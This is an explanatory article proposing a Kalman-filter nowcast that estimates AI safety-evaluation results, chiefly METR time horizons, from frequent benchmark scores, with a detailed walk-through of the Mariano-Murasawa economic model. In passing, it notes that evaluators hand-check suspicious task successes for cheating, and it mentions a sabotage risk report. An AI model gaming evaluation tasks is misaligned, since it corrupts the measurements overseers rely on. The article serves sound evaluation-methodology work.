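# Nowcasting AI capability from frequent benchmark scores and infrequent safety evaluations with a mixed-frequency state-space model

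## Why combine frequent benchmark scores with rare safety evaluations

Nowcasting means estimating the current value of something that nobody has yet measured directly. Economists developed the practice because official statistics arrive late. In May, for example, a finance ministry doesn't yet have growth figures for the spring quarter, so its economists estimate growth from monthly data on jobs, factory output and retail sales. People who track AI capabilities have a similar problem. Some measurements of a new model are cheap and appear within days of its release. The measurements that bear most directly on whether the model is dangerous are expensive and can take weeks or months, and many models never get them. A nowcast for AI would use the cheap measurements to estimate what the expensive ones would show today.

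### Benchmarks and evaluations, and what they cost

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A tester gives the tasks to a model and reports the percentage it completes successfully. When a program does the marking, the tester can repeat the exercise for every release, and the cost is mostly the price of the model's computation. As an illustration, if a benchmark has 500 questions, the model writes 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) on each, and the developer charges $25 per million tokens, the run costs $250. Such low costs help explain why scores are plentiful, although benchmarks in which the model works through many steps with software tools cost considerably more. Writing the questions also costs more. GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, cost about $100,000 to create, but testers can reuse the questions for every later model.

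A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing the leading models as their scores approach its ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which leaves almost no room for improvement because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The research group Epoch AI gets a longer series by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, has an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and o1, released three months later, has an ECI of 142.7. This is roughly the form of data a nowcaster wants, with a dated score and a margin of error for nearly every important release.

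A safety evaluation usually needs people as well as computers. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and records their times. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein roughly estimated that these human baselines had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and said that creating the tasks had cost even more.

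Human baselines cost more for longer tasks. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and METR has to find an experienced programmer who is free for a month. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work, and an estimate from early 2026 puts the cost at more than $1 million. That is roughly $300 an hour, six times the minimum, so the estimate presumably includes higher pay for specialists and an allowance for failed attempts, whose times METR does not use. At $50 an hour, the same work would still cost $160,000. METR has kept costs down by measuring fewer human times. When it released a larger set of tasks in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

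These sums pay for a set of tasks that METR can use on many models. Evaluating each model then takes further work, though less than building the tasks. An evaluation requires about 1,000 runs, six per task, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs could in principle finish in a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to find the software setup that suits the model, restart runs that broke, and check suspicious successes by hand for cheating. A nowcast could replace some of this recurring work, or at least provide an estimate during the wait. It could not replace building harder tasks, because the nowcast could not be checked without them.

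Other evaluations are slower. Uplift trials, which compare people working with an AI system to people working without one, can run for months. METR ran one with open-source software developers. Rein told AXRP that they worked about 20% slower with AI and badly misjudged its effect on their speed, so a questionnaire would have given the wrong answer. Evaluations that depend on special access to a company are slower still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that colleagues at METR had worked on the assessment for "the last few months". Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A rare observation that arrives months late and that outsiders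 can hardly check is close to the worst case for a statistical model.

### The gap in the summer of 2026

METR evaluates models without a fixed schedule. Its public log lists new results on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, about one a month, and METR warns that it has limited capacity and may skip releases. The last of these entries, on 8 May 2026, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Newer frontier models had appeared by July, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) has benchmark scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The 8 May update was still the latest in the log on 6 October, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* noted. METR's next general update came on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment,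 Shetty and colleagues (2026).

The 196 days from 8 May to 20 November happen to equal METR's estimate of the average doubling time of the frontier time horizon between 2019 and 2025. Had that pace continued, the May reading would have been too low by a factor of two by November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a press summary of the November results, gives a doubling time of four months, which would make the factor about three.

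Extending the trend line can give a poor estimate for a new model because individual models depart from the trend. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. The basic case for using benchmark scores is that they provide information about a newly released model, which a trend line does not.

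The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few harder ones to establish an upper limit. The May entry came with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. So limited capacity was probably only part of the reason for the gap; METR also lacked tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models reliably. A nowcast made in July would have estimated a quantity that METR could not then have measured well. According to Newsroom America's summary, the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which need expert markers. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them judged none useful. This kind of marking takes more staff time for every model tested.

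### How a nowcast works

Most rich countries publish GDP, the total output of an economy, every quarter, some weeks after the quarter ends. Other countries can take far longer. *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* reports that The Bahamas released its 2024 figures at least eight months late and that only 55% of countries publish quarterly GDP in a timely way. In this example, GDP growth is the target, the quantity one wants to know but can measure only rarely. The indicators are cheap, frequent measurements that move with the target, and the mapping is the numerical relation that predicts the target from them. For AI, the target would be the result of a costly evaluation, such as a time horizon, and the indicators would be benchmark scores or an index of them.

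The simplest mapping is a regression of GDP growth on, say, industrial production, but it is awkward to use day to day because the data never arrive together. In mid-May, a forecaster may have employment figures for April, factory output for March and GDP only through the first quarter. The Economics Observatory describes the same problem at the Scottish Fiscal Commission, whose forecasters have to combine annual, quarterly and monthly series with values missing at the start and end.

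A state-space model deals with this by assuming that all the measurements depend on an unobserved quantity, the state. In economics the state is something like the underlying condition of the economy in a given month. A transition equation describes how the state changes from one month to the next, typically by carrying over much of its previous value and adding a random shock. A measurement equation describes how each published series depends on the state, with a separate error for each series. Because the state has a value in every month, the forecaster can leave out the GDP measurement until it arrives. In 2003, Roberto Mariano and Yasutomo Murasawa published the version that combines monthly series with quarterly GDP.

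This approach is reasonable for an economy because many series rise and fall together, so a single state can summarise them, and because booms and slumps persist, so last month's state helps estimate this month's. AI has rough counterparts to both patterns. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the best scores have risen fairly steadily. The analogy is loose, however, because AI models are separate products that companies release at irregular dates, rather than a single continuing system like an economy.

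The Kalman filter recursively updates the estimate of the state, and the variance of that estimate, as each measurement arrives. Suppose someone wants to know how much body fat they have. They can get a scan at a clinic only twice a year, but they can weigh themselves on a bathroom scale every morning. Fat is the state, the scan result is the target and the morning weight is the indicator. The current estimate is 20 kg of fat, with a standard error of 0.5 kg, and the rest of the body weighs 60 kg. The predicted weight is therefore 80 kg, but the scale shows 81 kg.

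Some of the extra kilogram may be fat, and some is probably water, which makes the weight swing by about a kilogram from day to day. The filter divides the extra kilogram according to the variances (squared standard errors) of the estimate and the scale, which are 0.25 and 1. It attributes a share of 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, to fat, which raises the estimate to 20.2 kg. If the measurement had come from a scan accurate to a quarter of a kilogram, the share would have been 0.8. On a day without a measurement, the estimate follows the transition equation and its variance grows.

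Now suppose the same person takes up weightlifting and gains three kilograms of muscle. The scale is still accurate, but the calculation counts much of the new weight as fat until the next scan. The relation between weight and body fat has changed, and the change can't be detected from weight alone. AI developers change how they train models all the time. The most important assumption in a nowcast of AI capability is that benchmark scores keep the same relation to evaluation results through such changes.

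### Which parts exist in AI measurement

As of December 2026, no published mixed-frequency state-space model appears to combine benchmark scores with AI safety evaluations. The method is established in economics and its parts exist in AI measurement, but combining them is a proposal.

When asked on AXRP whether time horizons were for forecasting or nowcasting, Rein said METR does a lot of nowcasting because people disagree, even inside METR, about how good current systems are. Rein meant studying present abilities directly, not using a statistical model to fill in missing evaluations.

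The measurement side is the most developed part. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), whose method Epoch AI uses for the ECI, estimates one hidden capability per model from its scores on many benchmarks. This is close to a measurement equation, but the method has no transition equation and uses no information about time. A trend appears only afterwards, when one plots the estimates against release dates. In a separate analysis of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI compared METR's time horizon with indices built from benchmarks, but did not use one to fill the gaps in the other.

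Kalman filters have also been used in AI training. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) uses one to track how difficult each training prompt is for a model as it learns. At each step, the filter updates its estimates only for the prompts just used in training, so the other prompts have no new observation, like GDP in a month without a release. The method aims to make training more efficient and does not involve safety evaluations.

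Some people already convert ECI scores into METR time horizons informally. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that at 80% success the converted figures are 33 times the horizon OpenAI finds in its internal work, and 41 times the horizon Google finds in its own. This is weaker evidence against the conversion than it seems, because METR's tasks are tidier than company work, and a horizon METR measured directly might also be well above the internal figures. An accurate nowcast of METR's result could therefore still be a poor guide to how a model performs on company work, so the choice of what to nowcast matters as much as the statistical method.

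## How the Mariano-Murasawa model joins monthly and quarterly data

Mariano and Murasawa (2000) introduced the statistical method in an August 2000 working paper, *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*. The best-known monthly indices of the American economy then left out GDP, presumably because it was quarterly. These included the Conference Board's composite index and an index from the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, who had estimated a single hidden factor behind four monthly series. A Japanese index did include a quarterly series, company profits, but its compilers drew straight lines between the quarterly figures and treated points on those lines as monthly data. Mariano and Murasawa extended the Stock-Watson model to include GDP without interpolation.

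### From monthly growth to quarterly growth

Nobody measures American GDP month by month, but the model assumes that a monthly value exists. Let Mₜ be GDP in month t, expressed at the same annual rate as the official figure, and let Qₜ be the official figure for the quarter that ends in month t. Mariano and Murasawa treat the quarterly figure as the geometric mean of its three months, which in logarithms is an ordinary average:

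ln Qₜ = ⅓ (ln Mₜ + ln Mₜ₋₁ + ln Mₜ₋₂)

Subtracting the same expression for the previous quarter gives quarterly growth, yₜ:

yₜ = ⅓ [(ln Mₜ − ln Mₜ₋₃) + (ln Mₜ₋₁ − ln Mₜ₋₄) + (ln Mₜ₋₂ − ln Mₜ₋₅)]

Each pair of round brackets contains a change over three months, which is the sum of three monthly changes. If gₜ = ln Mₜ − ln Mₜ₋₁ is growth in month t, the first pair equals gₜ + gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂, the second gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂ + gₜ₋₃, and the third gₜ₋₂ + gₜ₋₃ + gₜ₋₄. Across the three sums gₜ appears once, gₜ₋₁ twice, gₜ₋₂ three times, gₜ₋₃ twice and gₜ₋₄ once. Dividing by three gives the weights:

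yₜ = ⅓gₜ + ⅔gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂ + ⅔gₜ₋₃ + ⅓gₜ₋₄

To see why the weights rise and fall, suppose that GDP is flat, rises by 1% in a single month and then stays at the new level. If the rise comes in April, all three months of the spring quarter are 1% higher, so quarterly growth is 1%. If it comes in May, only two of the three months are higher, so GDP grows by ⅔% in the spring quarter and by the remaining ⅓% in the summer quarter. If it comes in June, GDP grows by ⅓% in spring and ⅔% in summer. Quarterly growth therefore depends on five months of monthly growth, two of them in the previous quarter.

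Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Nowcasting*, write the weights as 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 without dividing by three. This only changes the scale, so their hidden monthly series is a third of monthly growth.

The triangular pattern arises because GDP is a flow, which accumulates over the quarter. For a snapshot such as a price index, the change over a quarter is just the sum of the three monthly changes, each with a weight of 1 (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013, *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*). An evaluation of an AI model is closer to a snapshot, since it measures one model at one date. An AI nowcast could therefore drop the triangular weights and keep the rest of the method.

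### One factor behind five series

Mariano and Murasawa assume that monthly GDP growth and the four monthly indicators share one factor, fₜ. They first subtract each series' average, which removes the constants and leaves:

gₜ = fₜ + uₜ

xᵢₜ = βᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the growth of indicator i in month t, and βᵢ is its loading. The errors uₜ and eᵢₜ are movements specific to one series, such as a strike that cuts factory output but hardly affects anything else. Each error depends on its own two previous values plus a new shock. The shocks are normally distributed and independent of one another, so anything the series have in common comes from the factor. The general model allows more lags, and Mariano and Murasawa compared 20 combinations. They chose one lag for the factor and two for the errors because that combination scored best on the criterion that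 penalises extra parameters more heavily.

Because nobody observes gₜ, the equation for GDP has to refer to the quarterly figure. Replacing each gₜ in the weighted sum with fₜ + uₜ gives:

yₜ = (⅓fₜ + ⅔fₜ₋₁ + fₜ₋₂ + ⅔fₜ₋₃ + ⅓fₜ₋₄) + (⅓uₜ + ⅔uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂ + ⅔uₜ₋₃ + ⅓uₜ₋₄)

A state-space model predicts each month's measurements from that month's state, so the state must include every factor and error value in the measurement equations. Mariano and Murasawa use a vector of 30 numbers: the current value and four past values of the factor, and the same for each of the five errors. Each month, the transition equation computes six new values, one for the factor and one for each error, and moves the existing values down one place, so this month's fₜ becomes next month's fₜ₋₁.

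The equations don't determine the factor's scale, because doubling every value of fₜ and halving every loading would produce the same predictions. Stock and Watson fixed the scale by setting the factor's variance to 1, which leaves the factor without a natural unit. Mariano and Murasawa instead set GDP's loading to 1, which is why fₜ has no coefficient in the first equation. One unit of the factor then corresponds to one percentage point of monthly GDP growth. An indicator with a loading of 2 rises by two points when shared conditions raise GDP by one.

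They also set the factor's mean to GDP's average monthly growth rate, about 0.27%. Adding up the factor month by month then gives an index that can be read as monthly GDP, though not exactly, because monthly GDP growth also includes uₜ, which the index omits. The working paper describes the index as "essentially" an estimate of latent monthly GDP. The abstract of the journal version, *A new coincident index of business cycles* (Mariano and Murasawa, 2003), says only that the index is related to latent monthly GDP.

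### Filling the empty months

GDP enters the model as a monthly series with two of every three values missing. The standard Kalman filter needs a complete set of measurements each month, so Mariano and Murasawa fill each gap with a random number from a standard normal distribution. Filling the gaps this way does not distort the estimates.

They estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Call the parameters θ: the loadings, the persistence coefficients and the variances. The likelihood is a product with one term per month, and each term is the probability density of that month's data given all earlier data. The filler leaves the terms for months with a GDP figure unchanged. In a month without one, the data consist of the random number zₜ and the four indicators xₜ. Since zₜ is independent of everything else, the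 term splits in two:

p(zₜ, xₜ | earlier data; θ) = p(zₜ) × p(xₜ | earlier data; θ)

Multiplying over all the months gives:

likelihood with filler = likelihood without filler × product of all the p(zₜ)

The last product doesn't contain θ, so it rescales the likelihood by the same factor for every choice of parameters and doesn't move the maximum. The values of the random numbers don't matter either, and Mariano and Murasawa set them all to zero.

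The filler must also have no effect on the estimate of the state. In the empty months, they set GDP's row of the measurement equation to zero, so that the filler measures nothing except its own noise. With a single state of variance P, and a measurement with loading h and error variance R, the gain is:

gain = hP / (h²P + R)

The bathroom-scale example used this formula with h equal to 1. When h is 0 the gain is 0, whatever the filler's value. Giannone, Reichlin and Small's *Nowcasting* (2007) gets the same result by keeping the loading and making R infinite for a missing value. Bańbura and colleagues (2010) explain that one can also think of the filter as discarding the rows that have no data.

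In months without a GDP figure, the four monthly indicators update the estimate of the factor. When a GDP figure arrives, its innovation can change the estimates for the current month and the four before it, because the state vector contains all five months.

This argument takes the pattern of gaps as given. The calendar determines when GDP values are missing, so a gap carries no information about the economy. But evaluators choose which AI models to test. The device still works if they choose based on benchmark scores that are already in the state-space model. If they rely on private impressions of which AI models look dangerous, the gaps carry information and the estimates could be biased.

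### Results for the United States

Mariano and Murasawa applied the model to US data from January 1959 to December 1998. The monthly indicators were the four series in the composite index: nonfarm employment, personal income excluding government transfers, industrial production, and manufacturing and trade sales. The 2003 article extended the data to December 2000. *Mariano Murasawa JAE 2003*, a replication by the statistical software company Estima, gives estimates close to those in the working paper.

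| Monthly series | Standard deviation of growth, % | Loading, 2000 (standard error) | Loading ÷ standard deviation | Loading, Estima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.24 | 0.48 (0.04) | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Personal income | 0.42 | 0.83 (0.06) | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| Industrial production | 0.89 | 2.10 (0.13) | 2.4 | 2.16 |
| Sales | 1.05 | 1.71 (0.11) | 1.6 | 1.75 |

Industrial production has the largest loading, but it is also volatile, so a fair comparison divides each loading by the standard deviation. Industrial production still ranks first after this adjustment, while sales fall to last. Employment ranks above sales because it has little noise, even though its loading is the smallest of the four.

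The factor's persistence is 0.56 in both sets of estimates, so only 0.56³, or about 18%, of a shock to monthly growth remains after three months. A model like this can help to estimate the current quarter, but it is of little use for forecasting growth two or three quarters ahead.

The new index had a correlation of 0.984 with a Stock-Watson index that Mariano and Murasawa computed from the four monthly series alone, and 0.960 with the composite index. The composite index exactly matched nine of the 12 official dates for peaks and troughs, the Stock-Watson index eight and the new index seven. The new index turned one or two months before the other five dates, and Mariano and Murasawa suggest that some official dates may be late. Adding GDP changed the estimated business cycle very little and mainly gave the index a unit. Infrequent safety evaluations might similarly give an AI nowcast its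 unit, with benchmark scores supplying most of the movement.

None of these comparisons tests a nowcast. The index consists of smoothed estimates, which use the whole sample, including data from after the month being estimated. The working paper doesn't check how well the model would have predicted GDP before the GDP figures were released.

By a rough calculation from the estimates, the factor accounts for about 70% of the variance of quarterly GDP growth. The rest has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.92 for GDP growth itself. Even if a nowcaster could work out the factor exactly from the indicators, the nowcast of GDP growth would therefore typically be off by about half a point, though using GDP's own past might reduce that error.

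The part of GDP that the indicators don't share, uₜ, is the hardest to estimate. In the working paper, the coefficients of uₜ on its two previous values are −0.02 and −0.78. Estima gets 0.76 and −0.62, and suggests that the first coefficient in the 2003 article might be a misprint. That seems unlikely, because Proietti and Moauro, in *Dynamic Factor Analysis with Nonlinear Temporal Aggregation Constraints*, quote −0.04 from the article, close to the working paper's value. More likely, quarterly data can't distinguish between the two pairs of coefficients. The working paper's estimates imply a monthly variance of 0.49 for uₜ and Estima's imply 0.09, but with the triangular weights both give a quarterly variance of about 0.24. The quarterly figures show how far GDP departs from the factor over a whole quarter, but very little about what happens within it. Estimating the monthly path of an AI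 capability from a few evaluations a year would pose the same difficulty.

### What the model assumes

The most restrictive assumption is that the loadings are constant. The model uses the same loading for industrial production in 1959 and 1998, although manufacturing's share of the economy shrank in between. Bańbura and colleagues call constant parameters "an important limitation" of their 2010 model, which they had applied to the 2008 recession, a much deeper downturn than any in their sample. The pandemic later caused similar but larger failures. *Short-term GDP forecasting with a mixed frequency dynamic factor model* (2013) lets the variances of the factor and the series-specific errors change over time. This helps when shocks become larger or smaller, but not when an indicator's relation to GDP changes.

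The model also assumes Gaussian errors, meaning that shocks are normally distributed and very large ones almost never occur. The Kalman filter adjusts its estimate in proportion to the innovation, so a surprise ten times as large moves the estimate ten times as far. If the errors aren't normal, the filter still gives the best linear estimate, but a method that gave extreme readings less weight might do better.

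Mariano and Murasawa estimated 21 parameters from 479 months of growth rates for the indicators and roughly 160 quarterly readings of GDP. METR's public log has only 15 dates.

Murasawa tested the assumption of a single factor on the four monthly series and found strong evidence against it. Mariano and Murasawa (2004), in *Constructing a Coincident Index of Business Cycles Without Assuming a One-Factor Model*, therefore estimated monthly GDP directly. They used a vector autoregression, in which each series depends on past values of all the series, and kept the triangular weights and the treatment of missing months. They chose a model with one lag, which has 40 parameters, although one of their two selection criteria favoured ten lags, which would have required 265.

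The resulting index was more volatile than the composite index. It placed the end of the 1981–82 recession in January 1982, ten months before the official date, although a three-month moving average cut the difference to two months. Mariano and Murasawa now described their earlier model as misspecified but noted that it had produced a less volatile index. The published version, *A Coincident Index, Common Factors, and Monthly Real GDP* (Mariano and Murasawa, 2010), estimates both vector autoregressions and factor models.

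Estima found a similar trade-off in the model that uses only monthly data. Letting the series-specific errors affect one another improved the statistical fit, but the factor then had very little relation to recessions. The one-factor assumption is wrong for these data, but it helps make the factor interpretable. A nowcaster who added factors to fit many AI benchmarks would have to check that the estimated state still measured something useful.

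Proietti and Moauro object to the first step of the derivation, which uses a geometric mean. Official quarterly GDP is the sum of the three months, or their ordinary average at annual rates. A geometric mean is slightly lower than an ordinary average unless the three months are equal, so the model's monthly estimates don't add up to the official quarterly figure. The error is tiny in normal times, about 0.003% for monthly values of 100, 101 and 102. If output falls by 10% in the last month of a quarter, the error is about 0.12%, which starts to matter when average quarterly growth is 0.8%.

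Their solution keeps the exact sum and approximates it with a linear equation around a trial path for monthly GDP. They run the Kalman filter and smoother, use the result as the next trial path, and repeat until the path stops changing. A target measured at a single point in time doesn't have this problem, because there are no monthly values to add up.

### Staggered releases and the sources of a revision

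In the original application, the only gaps are the two months in each quarter without GDP. In practice, the monthly series also arrive at different times, so the most recent rows of the data are missing some values. Giannone and colleagues call this a "jagged edge".

Giannone and colleagues built a nowcast from about 200 American series, which arrive in 35 releases a month. They first dropped the months after the last one in which every series had a value, and estimated the loadings of two factors from the remaining data. Then they ran the Kalman smoother over all the data, including the recent months with missing values, which they gave infinite variance. Unlike Mariano and Murasawa, they left GDP out of the state-space model and predicted it afterwards with a regression on the factors.

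They tested the nowcast on 1995 to 2004, recreating the order in which data arrive but using the revised figures available in March 2005. The nowcast was less accurate than a naive forecast of constant growth until the employment report came out in the second month of the quarter. A survey of firms by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had a large effect because it was the first release with information about the current month. Industrial production is closely related to GDP but added little because earlier releases had already supplied most of the same information. An indicator's usefulness therefore depends on when it arrives as well as on its loading. Beyond the current quarter, neither the model nor a survey of professional forecasters did better than the naive forecast.

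A forecaster also needs to explain why a nowcast has changed. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, show how to divide each revision among the releases that caused it. Because the state-space model predicts every series, each release has an expected value, and only the difference from that value can change the nowcast:

revision = b₁ × (actual₁ − expected₁) + b₂ × (actual₂ − expected₂) + …

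Economists call these differences, or innovations, "news". Suppose the model predicts growth of 0.3% in industrial production and 0.2% in employment, and the published figures are 0.8% and 0.1%. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, industrial production raises the GDP nowcast by 0.10 points and employment lowers it by 0.06, for a net revision of 0.04. A strong figure doesn't change the nowcast if the model predicted it exactly. The weights depend on the estimated parameters and on which other data are already available, so the order of publication affects how much of a revision is attributed to each release.

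Bańbura and colleagues applied this in 2010 to the euro area's GDP for the last quarter of 2008, using 26 main series and updating the estimate twice a month from mid-July. The estimate stayed fairly flat until the business and consumer surveys for October, which caused the first large downward revision and pointed to falling output. Every later release lowered it further. For AI, such a breakdown could usefully show whether a higher estimate of some dangerous capability came from several benchmarks or from one surprising score, although any error in the loadings would make the breakdown wrong too.

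Bańbura and Modugno's estimation method also handles any pattern of missing data. It alternates between estimating the hidden values from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those values. *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on datasets* (Bańbura and Modugno, 2014) mentions young economies as a possible use, since many of their indicators have short histories. Short histories are a worse problem for AI benchmarks, because new ones start and old ones saturate within a few years.

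A mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression is a simpler alternative that has no state and predicts the quarterly figure directly from monthly values. Its coefficients follow a smooth curve with about two parameters, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate a separate coefficient for each of, say, twelve past months. The regression has to be estimated again for each forecast horizon and each pattern of available data. It also doesn't predict the indicators themselves, so it can't divide a revision into news from each release. But Bańbura and colleagues acknowledge in the 2010 paper that single-equation methods can be more robust when parameters are unstable. For AI, where training methods change often, that advantage could outweigh the loss of a detailed account of each revision.

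## Choosing the target, the indicators and the unit of time

Anyone nowcasting AI capability first has to decide what to estimate, which easily obtained measurements to use as indicators, and whether each row of data represents a month or a model. The Kalman filter narrows the choice of target because it works best when evaluators repeat a measurement in the same way and report a number with a margin of error. Few safety evaluations meet these conditions.

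| Target | Form of the result | How often it appears | Use in a Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Number with an interval | About monthly until May 2026, then a six-month gap | Yes, in logarithms |
| Uplift trial | Number with an interval | Rarely, with a new design each time | Only as an occasional check |
| Cyber evaluation | Success rate, often turned into a threshold verdict | With many major releases | The success rate, while the tasks stay the same |
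| High-access assessment | Judgement, sometimes with a number, partly redacted | A few times a year | Not as a regular series |

### Trials, verdicts and judgements

An uplift trial measures the effect of AI on human work, which people care about directly. But one or two trials can't show how uplift changes with benchmark scores, especially when each uses different people, tasks and models.

Substitutes that are easier to obtain have their own problems. *wunan's Shortform* discusses a system card (a developer's account of its own tests) in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The figures are doubted there because the developers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code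 is as good and as concise as before, Kwa infers that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's figure is also a model's prediction from an indicator, so it can't serve as an independent target.

In a cyber evaluation, a model typically has to find and exploit weaknesses in test software or a simulated network. A filter can use the share of challenges the model solves, provided the evaluator keeps the challenges and the model's tools the same. Developers often use different challenges, so a nowcaster would probably need a separate series for each developer.

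Developers often publish only which side of a threshold a model falls on. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes a survey in which researchers said Claude could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The standard Kalman filter can't use a yes-or-no answer, although more complicated filters can. How much the answer changes the capability estimate depends on where the threshold is. Suppose the estimate is 10, with a standard error of 1. If the threshold is also 10, a reliable "no" lowers the estimate by 0.8. If the threshold is 12, the same answer lowers it by less than 0.1, because a "no" was already likely.

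Some verdicts are harder to use because they describe the developer's uncertainty. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent after failing to rule out that these systems could help people create biological weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A more cautious company could have reached the same verdict about a weaker model.

High-access assessments use the best evidence, but they don't form a series. In March 2026, METR (2026) gave feedback on Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and judged that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. Unlike these two reviews, the November assessment produced a numerical estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in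 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the main result, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, but was not fully confident in this.

That number would still be an awkward target because it describes how fast one company is progressing rather than how capable one model is. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't recalculate the result or estimate its error. Mowshowitz's summary also cites Anthropic's faster progress on the ECI. If METR's estimate relied on the ECI, predicting that estimate from ECI scores would be partly circular.

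Anthropic's policy sets a related threshold, "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. An estimate of about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, is compatible with either view.

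### How METR estimates a time horizon

The time horizon is the most practical target because METR publishes a number and an interval for many models. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. It then fits a curve for each AI model:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, H, the left side is zero, so:

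log₂ H = α / β

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. Doubling the task length to eight hours reduces its chance of success from 50% to about 35%. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

The curve describes an average over very different tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the fitted curves would imply about 60% if runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the same number of independent runs would, so estimating the horizon more precisely mostly requires more tasks.

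METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on the longer tasks in the November suite, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

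A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 196 days for 2019 to 2025. However, the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A nowcaster should therefore estimate the growth rate and allow it to change, instead of fixing it at the latest published figure.

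When the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, which suits a linear transition equation. One unit of log₂ H is one doubling, so the current doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a rate of 1/3.6, or about 0.28 units a month.

### Measurement error in the time horizon

Measurement error can be expressed in the same units. If the errors in log₂ H are roughly normal, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width in doublings by 3.92 gives the standard error. Multiplying that by 3.6 converts it into months of progress at the latest rate.

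| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Standard error, doublings | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 0.54 | 1.9 |
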